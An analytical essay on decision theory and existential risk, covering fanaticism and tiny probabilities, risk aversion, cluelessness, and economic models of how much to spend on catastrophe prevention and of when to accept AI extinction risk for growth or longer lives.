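Two people can agree about how likely extinction is, how far a programme would reduce the risk and how many lives are at stake, and still disagree about whether to fund it, because they may use different rules for turning those numbers into a decision. The usual rule is to maximise expected value, which is a special case of expected utility theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists four major challenges to that theory: unbounded or infinite value, goods that can't be measured against each other, imprecise probabilities, and aversion to risk. All but the second matter a great deal when the whole human future is at stake.

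### Fanaticism

Bostrom estimates that a civilization spread across many stars could support at least 10^52 human lives in digital form. Even if that estimate has only a 1% chance of being right, the expected number of lives is 10^50. Now suppose a donor can either save a billion people for certain or cut the risk of extinction by 10^-30, which is about the chance of correctly calling a hundred coin tosses in a row. The cut is worth

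10^-30 × 10^50 = 10^20 lives

That is a hundred billion times as many as the donor could save for certain. In *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, Tarsney (2023) uses Bostrom's figures to show how easily such reasoning favours tiny changes in probability over enormous, certain benefits.

Fanaticism is the claim that a chance of a large enough good, however tiny, outweighs any certain good. Expected value implies this whenever there is no limit to how good an outcome can be, because a larger prize can always make up for worse odds. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2022) describes someone with $2,000 who can either prevent one death from malaria or pay for research that has a minute chance of letting blissful minds run forever on an exotic form of matter. Expected value favours the research even if its chance of success is 1 in 10^100.

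The philosopher Bradley Monton would round very small probabilities down to zero before calculating anything. He calls this "Nicolausian discounting" after the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli, who suggested it in 1714 (Wikipedia, *Nicolausian discounting*). Monton argues that people only live once. Someone who could take the same long shot billions of times would almost certainly come out ahead, but nobody lives long enough to do that.

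Wilkinson finds this plausible for choices about one's own life, but not for moral choices. How well the world goes depends on countless decisions by different people, and if all of them maximize expected value, some of their long shots will succeed. This reply works well when the long shots are independent, as with thousands of separate medical research projects. It is weaker for extinction, because all efforts to reduce the risk fail together if humanity dies out.

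Smith, in *Is Evaluative Compositionality a Requirement of Rationality?*, has a different argument, which Wilkinson sets out. Everyone agrees that people may ignore outcomes with a probability of zero. But real people can't calculate with unlimited precision, so any rule has to tolerate small errors, and people may therefore also ignore outcomes whose probability is very close to zero. Wilkinson replies that this new rule would have to tolerate small errors too. If people may ignore probabilities below one in a million, they may ignore those below two in a million, then three, and eventually everything. (Smith seems to prefer a version in which the threshold varies from case to case and stays below the least likely outcome whenever there are finitely many. That version doesn't rule out fanaticism.)

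The result of rounding down also depends on how finely someone divides the possibilities. In a raffle with ten million tickets and a different prize for each, every prize has a one in ten million chance, so a rule that ignores chances below one in a million would ignore the whole raffle. Cibinel argues in *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting* (2023) that attempts to separate harmless cases like the raffle from the troublesome ones have their own difficulties. Barrington argues in *Deontological decision theory* (2022) that people who ignore a possibility become indifferent to how likely it is and how bad it would be. With a threshold of one in a million, they wouldn't care whether a reactor had a one in two million or a one in two trillion chance of exploding, or whether the explosion would kill ten people or ten million.

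*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) repairs the proposal by having an agent ignore the extremes of each gamble instead of individual outcomes. With a threshold of one in a million, the agent sets aside the best and worst millionth of the possibilities and uses them only to break ties. This solves the raffle problem, but creating 10^80 good lives with a probability just below the threshold would still be no better than creating one with a probability just above it.

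A more modest defence of rounding down is that people can't estimate such small probabilities well enough to act on them. Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* makes an argument of this kind. If someone calculates that a plan has a 10^-30 chance of working, the chance that they have made a mistake is far greater than 10^-30. That is a strong reason to distrust the donor's figure, but it doesn't justify replacing it with zero, since the true probability could be higher.

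### The cost of refusing long shots

Many people reject fanaticism simply because it seems absurd. Wilkinson doubts that this intuition is reliable, citing experiments in which many people considered an operation with a 1% risk of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk, and others would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. If people treat a 1% chance as zero, their intuitions about a one-in-a-billion chance are weak evidence against fanaticism.

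Wilkinson also argues that anyone who rejects fanaticism will make strange judgements elsewhere. Suppose Anna would not give up saving 1,000 lives for a one in a billion chance of saving any number of people, however large. If she would give up saving one life for such a chance when the number is large enough, then multiplying the lives on both sides of that trade by 1,000 reverses her judgement, even though the probabilities and the ratio of lives stay the same. If she would not give up even the smallest certain benefit for a one in a billion chance of any prize, then somewhere between one in a billion and certainty there must be two almost identical probabilities where no prize at the lower one is better than even a trivial prize at the higher one.

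Wilkinson's most surprising argument concerns the ancient Indus Valley, a civilization historians know little about. Suppose Anna cares about the total value of everything that ever happens, including how well people lived there, which she can't affect. She can either add a guaranteed benefit of 1 to that total or take a one in a billion chance of adding an enormous amount. The guaranteed benefit lifts the total to a given level only if it would otherwise fall short by less than 1. The long shot can make up a much larger shortfall, but only if it succeeds. If Anna's uncertainty about the past is spread widely enough, the long shot is more likely to make the difference, whatever the level. It therefore gives her at least as good a chance of reaching every level, and a better chance of reaching some. Almost every theory of rational choice implies that she should take it.

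Yet if Anna rejects fanaticism, she might prefer the certain benefit once she learned from historians exactly how well people in the Indus Valley lived, whatever the answer was. She would then know in advance that more research would reverse her choice, but she couldn't reverse it without doing the research. Wilkinson thinks this is more absurd than fanaticism.

The argument requires her uncertainty to leave very large totals fairly likely. For one suitable family of distributions, the spread has to be at least a billion times the certain benefit in this example. Wilkinson cites Tarsney's argument that people's uncertainty about how many planets are inhabited is wide enough for the argument to work at odds of one in a billion, and probably at much longer odds. The argument also assumes that people should choose by the total value of the universe instead of by the difference they make to it,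 and rejecting that assumption has drawbacks too. Bottomley and Williamson (2024) reply in *On the Offense against Fanaticism* by defending attitudes to risk that depend on how much is at stake.

### The paradox of the devil's deals

Beckstead and Thomas imagine a dying woman whom God has given a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999. She accepts, and he offers 100 years with probability 0.999^2, then 1,000 years with probability 0.999^3, and so on. Each swap multiplies the prize by ten and lowers her chance by only 0.1%, so each seems worth taking. After 50,000 swaps, she has a ticket for 10^50,000 years that works with a probability of less than 1 in 10^21, and she dies that night.

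There are only three ways to respond, and Beckstead and Thomas argue that each is hard to accept:

| Response | What it says about the deals | A further cost |
|---|---|---|
| Timidity | At some point, no prize is large enough to justify a slightly lower chance | What happens in distant galaxies can change which option is better here |
| Recklessness | A large enough prize makes even the final ticket better than a certain year | Any chance of an infinite benefit beats any finite one |
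| Non-transitivity | Each ticket is better than the one before, but the last is not better than the first | "Better than" no longer puts the options in order |

People who reject fanaticism naturally choose timidity, and they usually justify it by putting an upper limit on value. Suppose ten billion extra years of happy life come very close to that limit. One coin toss gives a person ten billion extra years for heads and an hour of misery for tails. Another gives the same person 10^80 extra years for heads and an hour and one second of misery for tails. On the timid view, the first toss can be better, because the additional years add almost nothing while the additional second of misery counts in full.

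A limit on value can even favour long shots. In a utopia with a long and happy recorded history, the world may already be close to the limit, so a modest benefit for everyone alive adds almost nothing. But if historians slightly suspect that the records were faked and the past was terrible, a benefit that reaches only a few people, and only if the suspicion is correct, may count for more than the modest benefit for everyone.

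Recklessness, essentially another name for fanaticism, leads to an obsession with infinity. Beckstead and Thomas imagine descendants who have reached the limits of technology and are almost sure that an infinite benefit is impossible. They could build an excellent society, but if they are reckless they will probably spend nearly everything on looking for an infinite benefit, and they will stop only if they become completely certain that it is impossible.

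People who are unsure which view is right might maximize expected utility across the theories they find possible. Even slight confidence in a reckless theory would then make their choices reckless. Beckstead and Thomas regard this as a problem for that way of handling moral uncertainty as much as an argument for recklessness.

Tarsney's conclusion that rationality may not require anyone to accept or refuse long shots for huge prizes seems the most sensible one. If so, a donor who saves the billion people makes no mistake, and the calculation of 10^20 lives doesn't oblige her to choose otherwise.

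### Whether preventing extinction is a long shot

Tarsney points out that existential risk, which looks like the main practical example of fanaticism, differs from the devil's last deal, where a good outcome is almost impossible. If the risk of extinction this century is 5%, humanity has a 95% chance of surviving it, and a project that cuts the risk by one in a billion very slightly raises a probability that was already high. Voting is similar, because a voter's candidate usually has a reasonable chance of winning anyway, and one more vote very slightly improves it.

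Rules that ignore tiny probabilities often don't ignore tiny changes in ordinary ones. Under Beckstead and Thomas's repaired rule, neither a 5% chance of extinction nor a 95% chance of survival falls in the extremes, so a one in a billion change to either still counts. According to a forum *Summary* of work by the philosopher Petra Kosonen, discounting small probabilities protects people from obvious swindles but doesn't defeat longtermism. If donors instead round down the chance that their own gift makes the difference, a large group of them could all refuse to give, even though their gifts together would cut the risk substantially.

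Greaves and MacAskill make a related point about seat belts and cycle helmets, which people wear even though any one journey is very unlikely to end in a crash. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* replies that the lifetime chance of dying in a car crash is about 1 in 100, so someone who buckles up for one trip may be following a general policy against a fairly large risk. It doesn't follow that people should make any sacrifice for a one in a million chance of a huge benefit. The reply is fair, but it also helps the case for existential risk. If we should judge policies rather than single acts, a government should consider what a whole programme of pandemic defence would achieve rather than what each pound would.

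Whether the probability is tiny therefore depends on the scale of the decision. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures for pandemics, $100 cuts the risk of extinction by about 2 × 10^-16, but their whole $250 billion programme cuts it by about one in two million. If the total risk is close to Ord's one in six, a programme that removed a hundredth of it would have about a 1 in 600 chance of saving humanity, which is too large for any sensible threshold for ignoring small probabilities to exclude.

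Estimates of the size of the future can also depend on tiny probabilities. A 5% or even 0.5% chance that humanity will soon be safe for a very long time is not tiny. But a calculation that depends on 10^52 digital lives may rest on a scenario that people have almost no evidence for, and worries about fanaticism apply to it in full.

### Risk aversion and hastening extinction

Judged by expected value, a gamble is exactly as good as its average outcome. Many people would rather save 10 lives for certain than take an even chance of saving 9 or 11, and may think caution is especially appropriate when others bear the risk. Pettigrew, in *Should Longtermists Recommend Hastening Extinction Rather Than Delaying It?*, argues that such caution can count against preventing extinction, because most ways of making a long happy future more likely also make a long miserable one more likely, though by a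 smaller amount.

Suppose a long happy future is worth 100, a long miserable one −100, and both extinction and a middling future 0. (The deaths of everyone alive today would barely register on this scale.) A project cuts the risk of extinction from 10% to 9%, and the other possibilities grow in proportion:

| | Happy | Middling | Extinct | Miserable | Expected value | Risk-averse score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
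| Without the project | 18% | 63% | 10% | 9% | 9.0 | −13.95 |
| With the project | 18.2% | 63.7% | 9% | 9.1% | 9.1 | −14.06 |

The last column uses a simple version of a theory by the philosopher Lara Buchak. It starts from the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by the square of the chance of doing at least that well. Without the project, there is a 91% chance of avoiding misery and an 18% chance of a happy future:

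−100 + 0.91^2 × 100 + 0.18^2 × 100 = −13.95

Squaring the probabilities barely reduces the weight of likely improvements but greatly reduces that of unlikely ones, so avoiding misery matters more than reaching happiness. The project raises the probability of a happy future by twice as much as that of a miserable one, but it still lowers the risk-averse score. Raising the risk of extinction to 11% would increase the score by about 0.11. Pettigrew argues that morality requires some risk-averse rule of this kind.

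Even someone who accepts such a rule has better options than hastening extinction. In this example, shifting one percentage point of probability from a miserable future to a middling one improves the score by 1.83, more than sixteen times as much as adding a percentage point of extinction risk. A cautious person should therefore look first for ways to prevent terrible futures, though these may be harder to find. With different probabilities, such as a 1% chance of a miserable future and a 50% chance of a happy one, preventing extinction would improve the score.

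It is also unclear whose attitude to risk should count. People often defer to the attitudes of those who will bear a risk, as a doctor does with a patient. But the people who would live in the distant future don't exist yet, and what happens now affects who they will be and how they will feel about risk.

Zhao argues in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value* that all but the most risk-averse people would prefer to maximize expected value every time they face a long series of decisions, because good and bad luck tend to even out over the series. The argument is strong for donations to hospitals, where one failure doesn't cause the next. For extinction, it has the same problem as Wilkinson's reply to Monton, because humanity has only one long-term future and many decisions about it may all turn out badly together.

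### Comparing claims one by one

Other critics, such as contractualists who follow Scanlon, object to adding up benefits across people at all. Most people would save one person's life rather than cure any number of mild headaches. The philosopher Emma Curran applies this objection to longtermism in a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism*, edited by Greaves and colleagues. She argues that efforts to prevent extinction give each future person only a tiny chance of a benefit, so each has only a very weak claim to help.

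Greaves and MacAskill's figures show how weak each future person's claim is. Spending $4,000 on bednets saves about one life. Spending the same sum on preparing for pandemics cuts the risk of extinction by about 7 × 10^-15. For someone who would otherwise have 80 years of life, that chance is worth about 18 millionths of a second. If there would be 10^18 future people, these fractions add up to about 7,000 lives, but anyone who compares claims one at a time weighs a child's life against at most 18 millionths of a second. Each future person's claim is in fact even weaker, since any particular future person probably won't be born even if humanity survives.

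This approach has an awkward consequence even when everyone affected is already alive. Suppose a vaccine lowers each of a billion people's risk of death by one in a million. It will save about 1,000 lives, but each person's claim is tiny, so the approach seems to favour rescuing one trapped miner instead. Someone could avoid this by considering the 1,000 people who will actually die without the vaccine, each of whom loses a whole life. This helps much less with extinction, because if humanity dies out, the future people who missed out never exist to have a claim. Curran argues that their claims are very weak whether we count risks or actual losses.

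Greaves and MacAskill try to show that even people who reject consequentialism should put the far future first. Ordinarily, people may favour their families, keep promises even when breaking them would do somewhat more good, and spend money on themselves. But these permissions have limits. A parent may normally go to a child's birthday party instead of working, but not if an hour's work would save a city. Greaves and MacAskill argue that when the stakes are high enough, people ought to choose something close to the best option, and that the stakes are this high in the most important decisions people face today.

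Many people who believe in special duties would accept the example of the city. But each of its residents has a life at stake, whereas the stakes in the far future are enormous only if one adds up tiny chances for vast numbers of people. Curran objects to that addition, so defenders of the argument from high stakes can't answer the objection without first showing that such chances can be summed. The philosopher Charlotte Unruh rejects the duty for another reason. She argues in the same collection that people have a duty to do some good but not to make the future go as well as possible.

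### How the effects of an act fade

So far the probabilities have been small but known. In practice, nobody knows much about what present acts will do in a thousand years. *The epistemic challenge to longtermism* notes that societies may be so sensitive to small changes that nobody could measure the present precisely enough to predict how they will develop. It also notes that it is hard to find anyone who has ever successfully predicted the future even a few centuries ahead.

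In that paper, Tarsney (2023) builds two simple models to test whether this ignorance defeats longtermism. Someone tries to put the world into a better lasting state, such as one in which humanity survives the next thousand years. The effect continues until some later event cancels it. Humanity might die out anyway, for example, or another intelligent species might evolve and take the place of the one that died out. Three quantities matter most: the increase in the probability of the better state (Δp), its value per year (w), and the yearly chance that something cancels the difference (λ). If the value per year stays constant, the act is worth

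Δp × w/λ

Suppose $1 million raises the chance of survival by 2 × 10^-14, a deliberately cautious figure, and that eight billion people would be alive each year. The best health charities, at $100 per year of life, would gain 10,000 years for the same money. Preventing extinction does better only if λ is below about one in 60 million a year. With Greaves and MacAskill's figure for pandemics, about ninety times higher, λ has to be below about one in 700,000 a year. Both conditions are hard to meet, since asteroids a kilometre or more across strike more often than once in 700,000 years, though most would not kill everyone.

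In the other model, humanity settles space and the value per year grows with the cube of time. The total value is roughly proportional to 1/λ^4, so halving λ makes the act worth sixteen times as much. This model is the source of the threshold of about 1.3% per century for later extinction risk.

Because of that fourth power, unlikely optimistic assumptions can dominate the result. Suppose someone is 99% sure that λ is one in a thousand a year, but gives a 1% chance that it is one in 100,000. The act is worth 100 million times as much in the second case, which therefore accounts for nearly all of the expected value. Tarsney concludes that the case for longtermism looks robust for people who simply maximize expected value and don't mind relying on minuscule chances of astronomical benefits. For others, it may depend on plausible but uncertain beliefs about the world, such as whether humanity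 will settle space.

### Cluelessness

In his models, Tarsney assumes that people know whether an act makes the future better or worse and are unsure only about how long its effects will last. Cluelessness is a deeper problem, in which people can't say whether an act's total long-run effects are good or bad in expectation.

In *Cluelessness* (2016), Greaves distinguishes a harmless form of uncertainty about consequences from a serious one. Helping someone across the road slightly delays traffic, which changes when some couples conceive and therefore who is born. One of the new people might become a tyrant or prevent a tyrant from taking power. But there is no more reason to expect a tyrant after helping than after not helping, so these possibilities cancel out. The serious form arises when there are specific reasons on both sides and no clear way to weigh them. Saving children from malaria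 changes population growth, which may affect a country's income, politics and environment. Some of these effects may be good and others bad, and nobody knows which are larger.

Andreas Mogensen develops the problem in *Maximal Cluelessness*. If the evidence is too weak to support exact probabilities, a reasonable person may have to work with a range of them. Suppose bednets do 10 units of good in the near future, and a charity that grants wishes to sick children does 1. Depending on which probabilities one uses, the expected long-run effects of choosing bednets might be anywhere from −500 to +500, so bednets could be far better or far worse than the wishes. If an option is ruled out only when some alternative is better on every reasonable set of probabilities, it is permissible to give to either charity, which most effective altruists would find very hard to accept.

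Preventing extinction may seem to avoid this problem, because its main long-run effect is obviously that there are people in the future instead of none. But Tarsney notes in *Against Anti-Fanaticism* that history may be so sensitive to small changes that every choice has a substantial chance of causing a catastrophe and an almost equal chance of preventing one. When those chances come from accidents like the delayed traffic, they cancel out and leave the intended effect. In their chapter of *Essays on Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney distinguish a minimal longtermism, based on a small number of risks like extinction, from an expansive one, on which effects on the far future determine nearly every choice, and the minimal version needs far less foresight.

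People who try to prevent extinction can be unsure whether their method will work and whether the future will be good. A survey that looks for large asteroids is very likely to reduce the risk, but research on dangerous viruses could help people make vaccines or weapons, so it could reduce or increase the risk. Browning and Veit, whose chapter appears in a 2025 forum *Summary thread* on the collection, point out that humans kill more animals each year than the number of humans who have ever lived, and that many of these animals suffer. If human survival means vastly more factory farming, even the asteroid survey could do more harm than good.

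Beckstead and Thomas also argue that if infinite benefits are possible, tiny changes in their probability outweigh everything else, and it is usually impossible to know how an act affects that probability. They suggest that long-term survival may still be the best aim, because a flourishing civilization would be better placed to achieve infinite benefits if they exist. This is plausible, but it again assumes that those who survive will use their power well.

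Preventing extinction therefore seems to partly escape cluelessness. Someone who is confident that the future will be good and chooses a well-understood method has a clearer view of the long-run effects than someone who buys bednets for their effect on the year 3000. Anyone who lacks that confidence faces a range of possible values from negative to positive, as Mogensen's donor does, but the values are much larger in both directions.

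Even people confident about the future can't assume that extinction deserves priority over smaller catastrophes. In the *Summary thread*, Alexandrie and Eden (2025) compare extinction with a disaster that kills 10% of people. If the population recovers, few future lives are lost, and extinction is far worse per person killed. But if the population stays 10% lower forever, the disaster also removes 10% of all future lives, so preventing ten such disasters would save as many present and future lives as preventing one extinction. Of the three population models they consider, only the Malthusian one, in which people have more children when land and food are plentiful, clearly predicts a recovery after a pandemic. None predicts a recovery after an asteroid strike that destroys people, capital and natural resources in equal proportion.

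## What preventing extinction is worth to people alive now

Most of the problems with tiny probabilities and unknown consequences come from the distant future. One way to avoid them is to count only the people now alive, as the strictest person-affecting views require. With eight billion people alive, even a small reduction in the risk of extinction can save many lives in expectation, and governments already have a standard way of valuing small reductions in people's risk of death.

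### The value of a statistical life

Suppose 10,000 people each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying this year because of faulty brakes, and each would pay $1,000 for a repair. Together they would pay $10 million, and the repairs would prevent one death on average. Officials use choices like these to derive the value of a statistical life, which is the amount a government will spend to prevent one expected death. It isn't the price of a particular person's life, since hardly anyone would agree to die for $10 million.

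Economists estimate the value of preventing one death by asking people what they would pay for a little more safety, or by inferring it from behaviour, such as the extra wages that workers demand for dangerous jobs. Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* reports that the US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million per death prevented, within a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million.

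The method suits small risks better than large ones. At $10 million per life, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, and removing a 10% risk is worth $1 million, which is more than most people could pay. The figures also come from risks that people face separately. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, suggest that humanity may be less willing to risk extinction than individuals are to risk their own deaths, because individuals can leave children behind. If so, the usual figure understates the value of preventing extinction.

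### A cost-benefit case for prevention

Shulman and Thornley apply the method to "global catastrophes", which they define as events that kill at least five billion people. They take three estimates for the next hundred years from Ord: 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for a full-scale nuclear war. Ord's figure for an existential catastrophe from nuclear war is only a fiftieth of that 5%, because humanity would probably recover. The chance of avoiding all three catastrophes is 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95 = 0.83, which leaves a risk of 17% per century, or 1.85% per decade. An American therefore has about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next ten years, around ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

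The United States could pay for prototype vaccines, a system that monitors wastewater for new pathogens, more checks on nuclear programmes and research on AI safety. Shulman and Thornley project that a package of such measures would cost less than $400 billion over ten years and cut the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. With a world population of nine billion, each American's risk of death would fall by at least five ninths of that, or 0.055 points. The benefit to Americans is

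0.055% × 330 million people = 181,500 lives

181,500 lives × $7 million = $1.27 trillion

$1.27 trillion ÷ 1.07^10 = $646 billion

The calculation uses a discount rate of 7% a year over ten years, so the package passes a cost-benefit test even with a low value of life and a high discount rate. About $517 billion of the benefit goes to Americans already alive. Under assumptions Shulman and Thornley find more reasonable (a 0.5-percentage-point cut in risk, $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate), the benefits are more than twenty times the costs.

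The weak point is the assumption that the package would cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley judge that, across a great many worlds like ours, it would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand. The package breaks even if it cuts the risk by about 0.06 points. That is only a thirtieth of the risk Ord's figures imply, but if the risk is ten times smaller, the package has to remove a third of it, which is much harder to believe.

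The case for the pandemic measures is firmer. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and pandemics that bad have occurred about once a century. Cutting that 1% yearly risk by a fifth is therefore worth $32 billion a year, more than Shulman and Thornley expect the measures to cost. The measures would be worth funding even if no pandemic could kill five billion people.

Shulman and Thornley think governments should rely on this argument instead of the longtermist one, which would justify far too much spending. At $10 million per life, Bostrom's one-in-a-hundred-million cut in extinction risk is worth about $33 million to the Americans now alive. If a government valued his 10^16 future lives at the same rate, the cut would be worth $1,000 trillion, more than thirty times what the United States produces in a year. A government that acted on such figures would have to raise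 taxes, cut pensions and medical care, and spend the money on things like sealed underground colonies whose residents train to rebuild civilization. Shulman and Thornley call this "democratically unacceptable", meaning that no democratic government could adopt such a policy and keep it going.

They also argue that longtermists would lose little by settling for ordinary cost-benefit analysis, because the measures that best protect living people also do most to prevent extinction, and further measures reduce the risk by less. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen infects more than 1,000 people, and a 10% chance that such an outbreak becomes an existential catastrophe, so the risk of catastrophe is 1%. Safer research would halve the first chance, and early detection would halve the second. Either measure alone would cut the risk by half a percentage point, but adding the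 other would cut it by only another quarter of a point.

Refuges are an exception, since they would save few people now alive but might let survivors rebuild. Shulman and Thornley would fund them up to the amount citizens are willing to pay out of concern for the future. Even $5 a year from each American would raise $1.65 billion.

The argument about democracy is persuasive, since most people in the surveys by Schubert and colleagues didn't share Parfit's ranking unprompted. The claim that longtermists would lose little is less convincing, because the pathogen example shows why returns diminish but not how fast. A longtermist could reasonably think that measures that fail a cost-benefit test would still prevent a good deal of risk.

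### How much of national income to spend

The economist Charles Jones, whose work on AI and extinction Ord generalized, discusses how large the budget should be in *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?* (2025). He points out that Americans gave up nearly 4% of gross domestic product (GDP, the value of what a country produces in a year) in response to Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3%. He notes that many experts consider the risk from AI at least as high, though he doesn't claim that 4% was the right amount.

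A society should raise its safety budget until a further increase costs as much as the lives it saves are worth. Suppose it spends a share s of its income on safety and consumes the rest. Spending 1% more on safety would lower the risk of extinction by 0.01% of its level. If that risk is 1% over the next two decades, the reduction is one in a million. An average American's remaining life is worth $10 million, about 180 times the yearly consumption of $56,000, so the gain is 0.00018 of a year's consumption. The cost is 1% of the safety budget. Setting the two equal gives

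s/(1 − s) = 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%

The best budget is then about 1.8% of GDP, or roughly $500 billion a year for the United States.

Jones chose these inputs as low estimates. The baseline of the full model has a 1% risk that comes after ten years. Money can remove at most half of it, and spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of that half. The best budget is then 15.8% of GDP every year for a decade. Other assumptions give other budgets:

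| Change to the baseline | Best yearly budget, as a share of GDP |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| The risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| The danger comes after 20 years | 10.2% |
| Future people count to a modest degree | 29.5% |

In the bottom row, there is one future person for every person alive now, and a future person's whole life is worth twice as much as the remaining life of an average American. That triples the value at stake but less than doubles the budget, because each additional dollar buys less safety and leaves people with less to consume.

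The best budget is zero if even the first dollar would save less than a dollar's worth of life. In the baseline, the remaining life of an average American ten years from now is worth about 120 years of consumption. Half of a 1% risk to it is worth 0.6 years. Jones multiplies this by the number of years of spending and by the share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would remove:

0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3

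If the product falls below 1, the country should spend nothing. This happens if the risk is 0.1% instead of 1%, or if spending is five times less effective. Jones also ran ten million simulations with inputs drawn at random, including a risk between 0% and 2%. The best budget averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the runs.

The median sceptic in the Forecasting Research Institute's project on AI put the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 at 0.12%, so in Jones's baseline that sceptic should spend nothing. But this depends on how much risk the first dollars remove. In the baseline, spending 1% of a year's GDP, about $280 billion, removes roughly 0.35% of the risk. Greaves and MacAskill assumed that the first $1 billion would remove 1%, which makes early spending about 800 times as effective. If safety research can still reduce risk cheaply, a sceptic's budget should be small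 rather than zero. Neither assumption has much evidence behind it, so it would be a mistake to treat 15.8%, or any other single figure, as a target.

### Whether other spending saves more lives

The $10 million figure is a standard for what the American government should spend to protect Americans. A donor who cares equally about everyone alive can save lives far more cheaply. Worldwide, Shulman and Thornley's package would save at least five million lives in expectation (0.1% of five billion), at about $80,000 each. Bednets save a life for about $4,000, so the same money spent on them would save twenty times as many people. To match bednets, the $400 billion would have to save 100 million lives, which would require cutting the risk by 2 percentage points, more than the whole risk for the decade (1.85%).

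Parts of the package could still compete with bednets. On Greaves and MacAskill's assumption about the first $1 billion for AI safety, saving a living person costs $12,500 if the risk of extinction is 0.1%, about as much as with bednets if it is 0.3%, and $125 if it is Ord's 10%. The superforecasters' estimate for AI, 0.38% by 2100, is just above the break-even point.

This objection only slightly weakens the case for government spending. If the US government turned down pandemic defences, it would be unlikely to give the money to malaria charities instead, and many of its existing safety rules cost more per American life saved than Shulman and Thornley's package would. But the objection seriously weakens the claim that preventing extinction deserves special priority. If future generations are left out of the calculation, then on many estimates spending on malaria saves more lives for the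 same money than spending on extinction risk.

### Risking extinction for economic growth

People can also gain from some of the technologies that endanger them. *The AI Dilemma* (Jones 2024) examines when to continue with AI and when to stop, if AI raises economic growth but might kill everyone.

Suppose, as a simplified example, that AI raises growth to 10% a year, with a 1% chance of extinction in each year that people use it, and that growth ends when they stop. Another year of AI gives everyone 10% more to consume from then on, at a 1% risk of losing everything. The extra year is worth having as long as a year of life is worth less than ten years' consumption. Suppose a year of life is now worth six years' consumption. This ratio rises as people get richer, because extra consumption matters less to them while they have more to lose by dying. Eventually it passes ten, and they should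 stop using AI.

How soon people should stop using AI depends on η, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If η is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to welfare, and people should use AI for 40 years. By then they are 55 times as rich and have run a 33% risk of extinction. If η is 2, each doubling adds only half as much as the one before, and they should stop after four and a half years, with 57% more to consume and a total extinction risk of about 4%.

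Growiec and Prettner consider a benevolent planner who decides for all of humanity. The planner can accept ordinary growth of 1.75% a year or let AI take over the economy, which would bring much faster growth but might cause immediate extinction. If AI brings growth of 30% a year and δ is 3%, the planner should accept an extinction risk of up to 45% when η is 1, but only 0.28% when η is 1.5 and about 0.001% when η is 2. (The paper's text gives the middle figure as 0.0028%, but its table has 0.0028, which is 0.28%.) When η is above 1, the welfare that consumption can bring has a ceiling, so even explosive growth adds little. Growiec and Prettner consider values of η above 1 the most realistic and conclude that the world spends alarmingly little on AI safety.

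Their lowest figures depend heavily on the units of consumption. They measure consumption in multiples of the minimum that keeps a person alive, and their results correspond to a present level of about 47,000 times that minimum. With η at 2, a year of life is then worth about 47,000 years' consumption, whereas the American value of a statistical life implies about 4.5 years' consumption. Putting 4.5 into their model raises the acceptable risk from 0.001% to about 10%. The same change raises the figure for an η of 1 to 65%, so people whose welfare levels off quickly as consumption rises should still be far more cautious. But the model doesn't support accepting only minute risks for the sake of growth.

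None of these calculations includes the benefit of living longer. Jones found that if AI also lowers mortality, relatively large risks can be worth taking. Someone who is already rich gains little from another tenfold rise in income, but may gain a great deal from fifty more healthy years.

### Risking extinction for longer lives

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) develops this point into an argument for accepting very high risks. Bostrom compares building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will die within a century or so unless medicine improves enormously. Unlike Bostrom's earlier work, the paper deliberately leaves out future generations.

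The average person has about 40 years left to live. Bostrom supposes that superintelligence would develop treatments that keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If launching it has a chance x of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy as long as

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97%. The limit depends on how much longer people would live. If superintelligence extended the remaining 40 years only to 60, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

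Impatience also lowers the limit. With a constant yearly death rate m, a person can expect to live another 1/m years. If they also discount later years at a rate of δ, the rest of their life is worth 1/(m + δ) years of present life. The death rate m is 2.5% without superintelligence and about 0.07% with it. At a δ of 3%, the ordinary life is worth 1/0.055 = 18.2 years and the long one 1/0.0307 = 32.6 years, so the limit is

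1 − 18.2/32.6 = 44%

Bostrom gives the discounting formula but doesn't apply it to this choice. The results below for positive rates are new arithmetic, not Bostrom's own figures:

| δ | Highest acceptable risk if later life is as good as now | If later life is twice as good |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97% | 99% |
| 1.5% | 61% | 80% |
| 3% | 44% | 72% |
| 5% | 32% | 66% |

Here δ is people's impatience about their own lives, which is much less controversial than giving other people's lives less weight. Many people are also cautious about gambling with their remaining years. Bostrom notes that few would toss a coin to decide whether they live twice as long or die at once. Using the degree of caution he takes from health economics lowers the limit from 97% to 93% without discounting, and from 44% to about 35% with a δ of 3%. So a selfish but fairly cautious and impatient person should still accept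 a risk that most people would consider outrageous.

### When to launch

Besides launching immediately or never, people can launch after a delay. Waiting makes a launch safer, but people go on dying of other causes in the meantime. *‘The AI Dilemma’* (Houlden, 2024), a forum post that extends Jones's model, allows for safety to improve during a pause, and corrected calculations from 2025 show that some pause is best in certain cases. Bostrom likewise assumes that the risk of catastrophe falls by a fixed percentage each year that people wait.

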